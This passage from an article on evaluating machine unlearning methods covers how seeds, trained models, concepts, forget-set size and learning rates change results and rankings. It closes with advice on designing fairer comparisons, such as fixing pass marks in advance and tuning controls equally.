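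$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{edit}}}{J}\right)$$

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original training and σ²_edit the variance due to the edit. With one trained model, more edits shrink only the last term. For UNSIR's forget accuracy when removing a whole class, the two variances were about 38.6 and 22.9. Ten edits of one model give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, while one edit of each of ten models gives 2.5.

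Some methods involve no randomness, so repeating them on the same model always gives the same result, which can look like perfect reliability. SSD, which shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, should work this way, but its published code gave different results with different seeds. Lanyon and colleagues found that the code averaged the gradients of several examples before squaring them, when it should have squared them first. For two examples with gradients +1 and −1, this gives the weight an importance of 0 instead of the correct value of 1.

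After the correction, SSD gave identical results on the same model. But the standard deviation of its forget accuracy across trained models rose from less than half a point to about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues had not retuned the corrected version, which may explain some of the increase.

They also edited five small Llama models trained on TOFU, and gradient ascent's results covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. This variation matters for general claims about a method, but a developer who needs to edit one existing model cares mainly about the edit's effect on that model.

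The same reasoning applies to questions and concepts. With K concepts and n questions about each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{concept}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{K\,n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 between concepts and 0.50 between questions. A test with 1,000 questions about chess then estimates the method's average over concepts with a standard error of 0.20, almost all of it due to the choice of chess. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over ten concepts reduces the standard error to 0.065. More questions about chess would measure the chess edit very precisely but would not show whether the method can remove baseball.

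### How often rankings change

The results of published comparisons between methods often depend on the settings. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with KL Min on a model that answers questions about images. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the output on retain data. At one learning rate, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At a rate five times higher, KL Min won by a wide margin. A test of both methods at a single shared rate could therefore have favored either one.

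Chew and colleagues then tuned each of nine methods separately, using only the training examples, and tested them on new pictures and questions about the same real people, landmarks, cars and fruits. GradDiff came first on one model and second on another. MANU, a newer method that had beaten GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench, came sixth and fifth. The data also differed from MLLMU-Bench, so tuning may not explain the whole change. The rankings on the two models were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.75), but KL Min dropped from third to seventh.

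The learning rate had a similar effect in Khan, Laga and Sohel's (2026) audit of 234 edited models, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They report that a different method came closest to the reference at each of three learning rates on LLaVA with MMBench. Between the lowest and highest rates, 12 of the 15 pairs of methods reversed order. Because three seeds of one method at one rate aren't three independent results, they kept those seeds together when calculating confidence intervals. But the seeds changed only the edit, so the intervals don't include variation from the original training.

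The choice of forget set matters too, especially when the set is small. *RULER* (2026) repeated its experiments with five random forget sets on each of ten datasets. For one of its scores, the standard deviation between forget sets reached 0.112 when the sets had at most 12 examples, but was no more than 0.015 when they had at least 1,000. A single person's deletion request is likely to be small. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found large variation over ten random forget sets. It proposes searching for the set that is hardest to forget, which tests the worst case but doesn't estimate the average.

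Results can vary more across seeds as an edit proceeds. When *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its edits of a small Qwen model with four seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. Comparing two methods late in an edit may therefore take more seeds than comparing them early.

Large studies can still find consistent winners. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on image classifiers, using ten starting points each and more than 100,000 models in all. Two methods did consistently better than the rest when given suitable settings.

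### Designing a fairer comparison

The researcher should write down the pass mark before seeing any test results. For a concept edit, it could require an average excess over control of at least 0.10 and a loss of no more than one point on nearby subjects. Allowing a small loss keeps an edit from failing over a handful of questions. The researcher should not change the mark after a near miss. Khan and colleagues kept to their threshold when they excluded Qwen on ScienceQA for missing it by 0.01.

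Tuning and testing should use different concepts. Someone could choose the layer, learning rate and stopping point on chess, baseball and uranium, then freeze them and test on ten other concepts. If the edit and its control were equally good, the edit would do better on at least nine of the ten with probability 11/1,024, or about 0.01. Doing better on only eight would be less convincing, because the probability of at least eight is about 0.055.

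The control needs as much tuning as the edit. If the edit gets 20 settings, the control should also get 20, over a range of learning rates that suits it. Using the same learning rate for both isn't equal treatment, as Chew and colleagues' reversal of RMU and KL Min illustrates.

Finally, the researcher should report every candidate's score on each concept and seed, including the scores of candidates that failed. Readers can then see how many candidates the winner beat, and whether its lead is larger than luck would produce among that many equally good edits.
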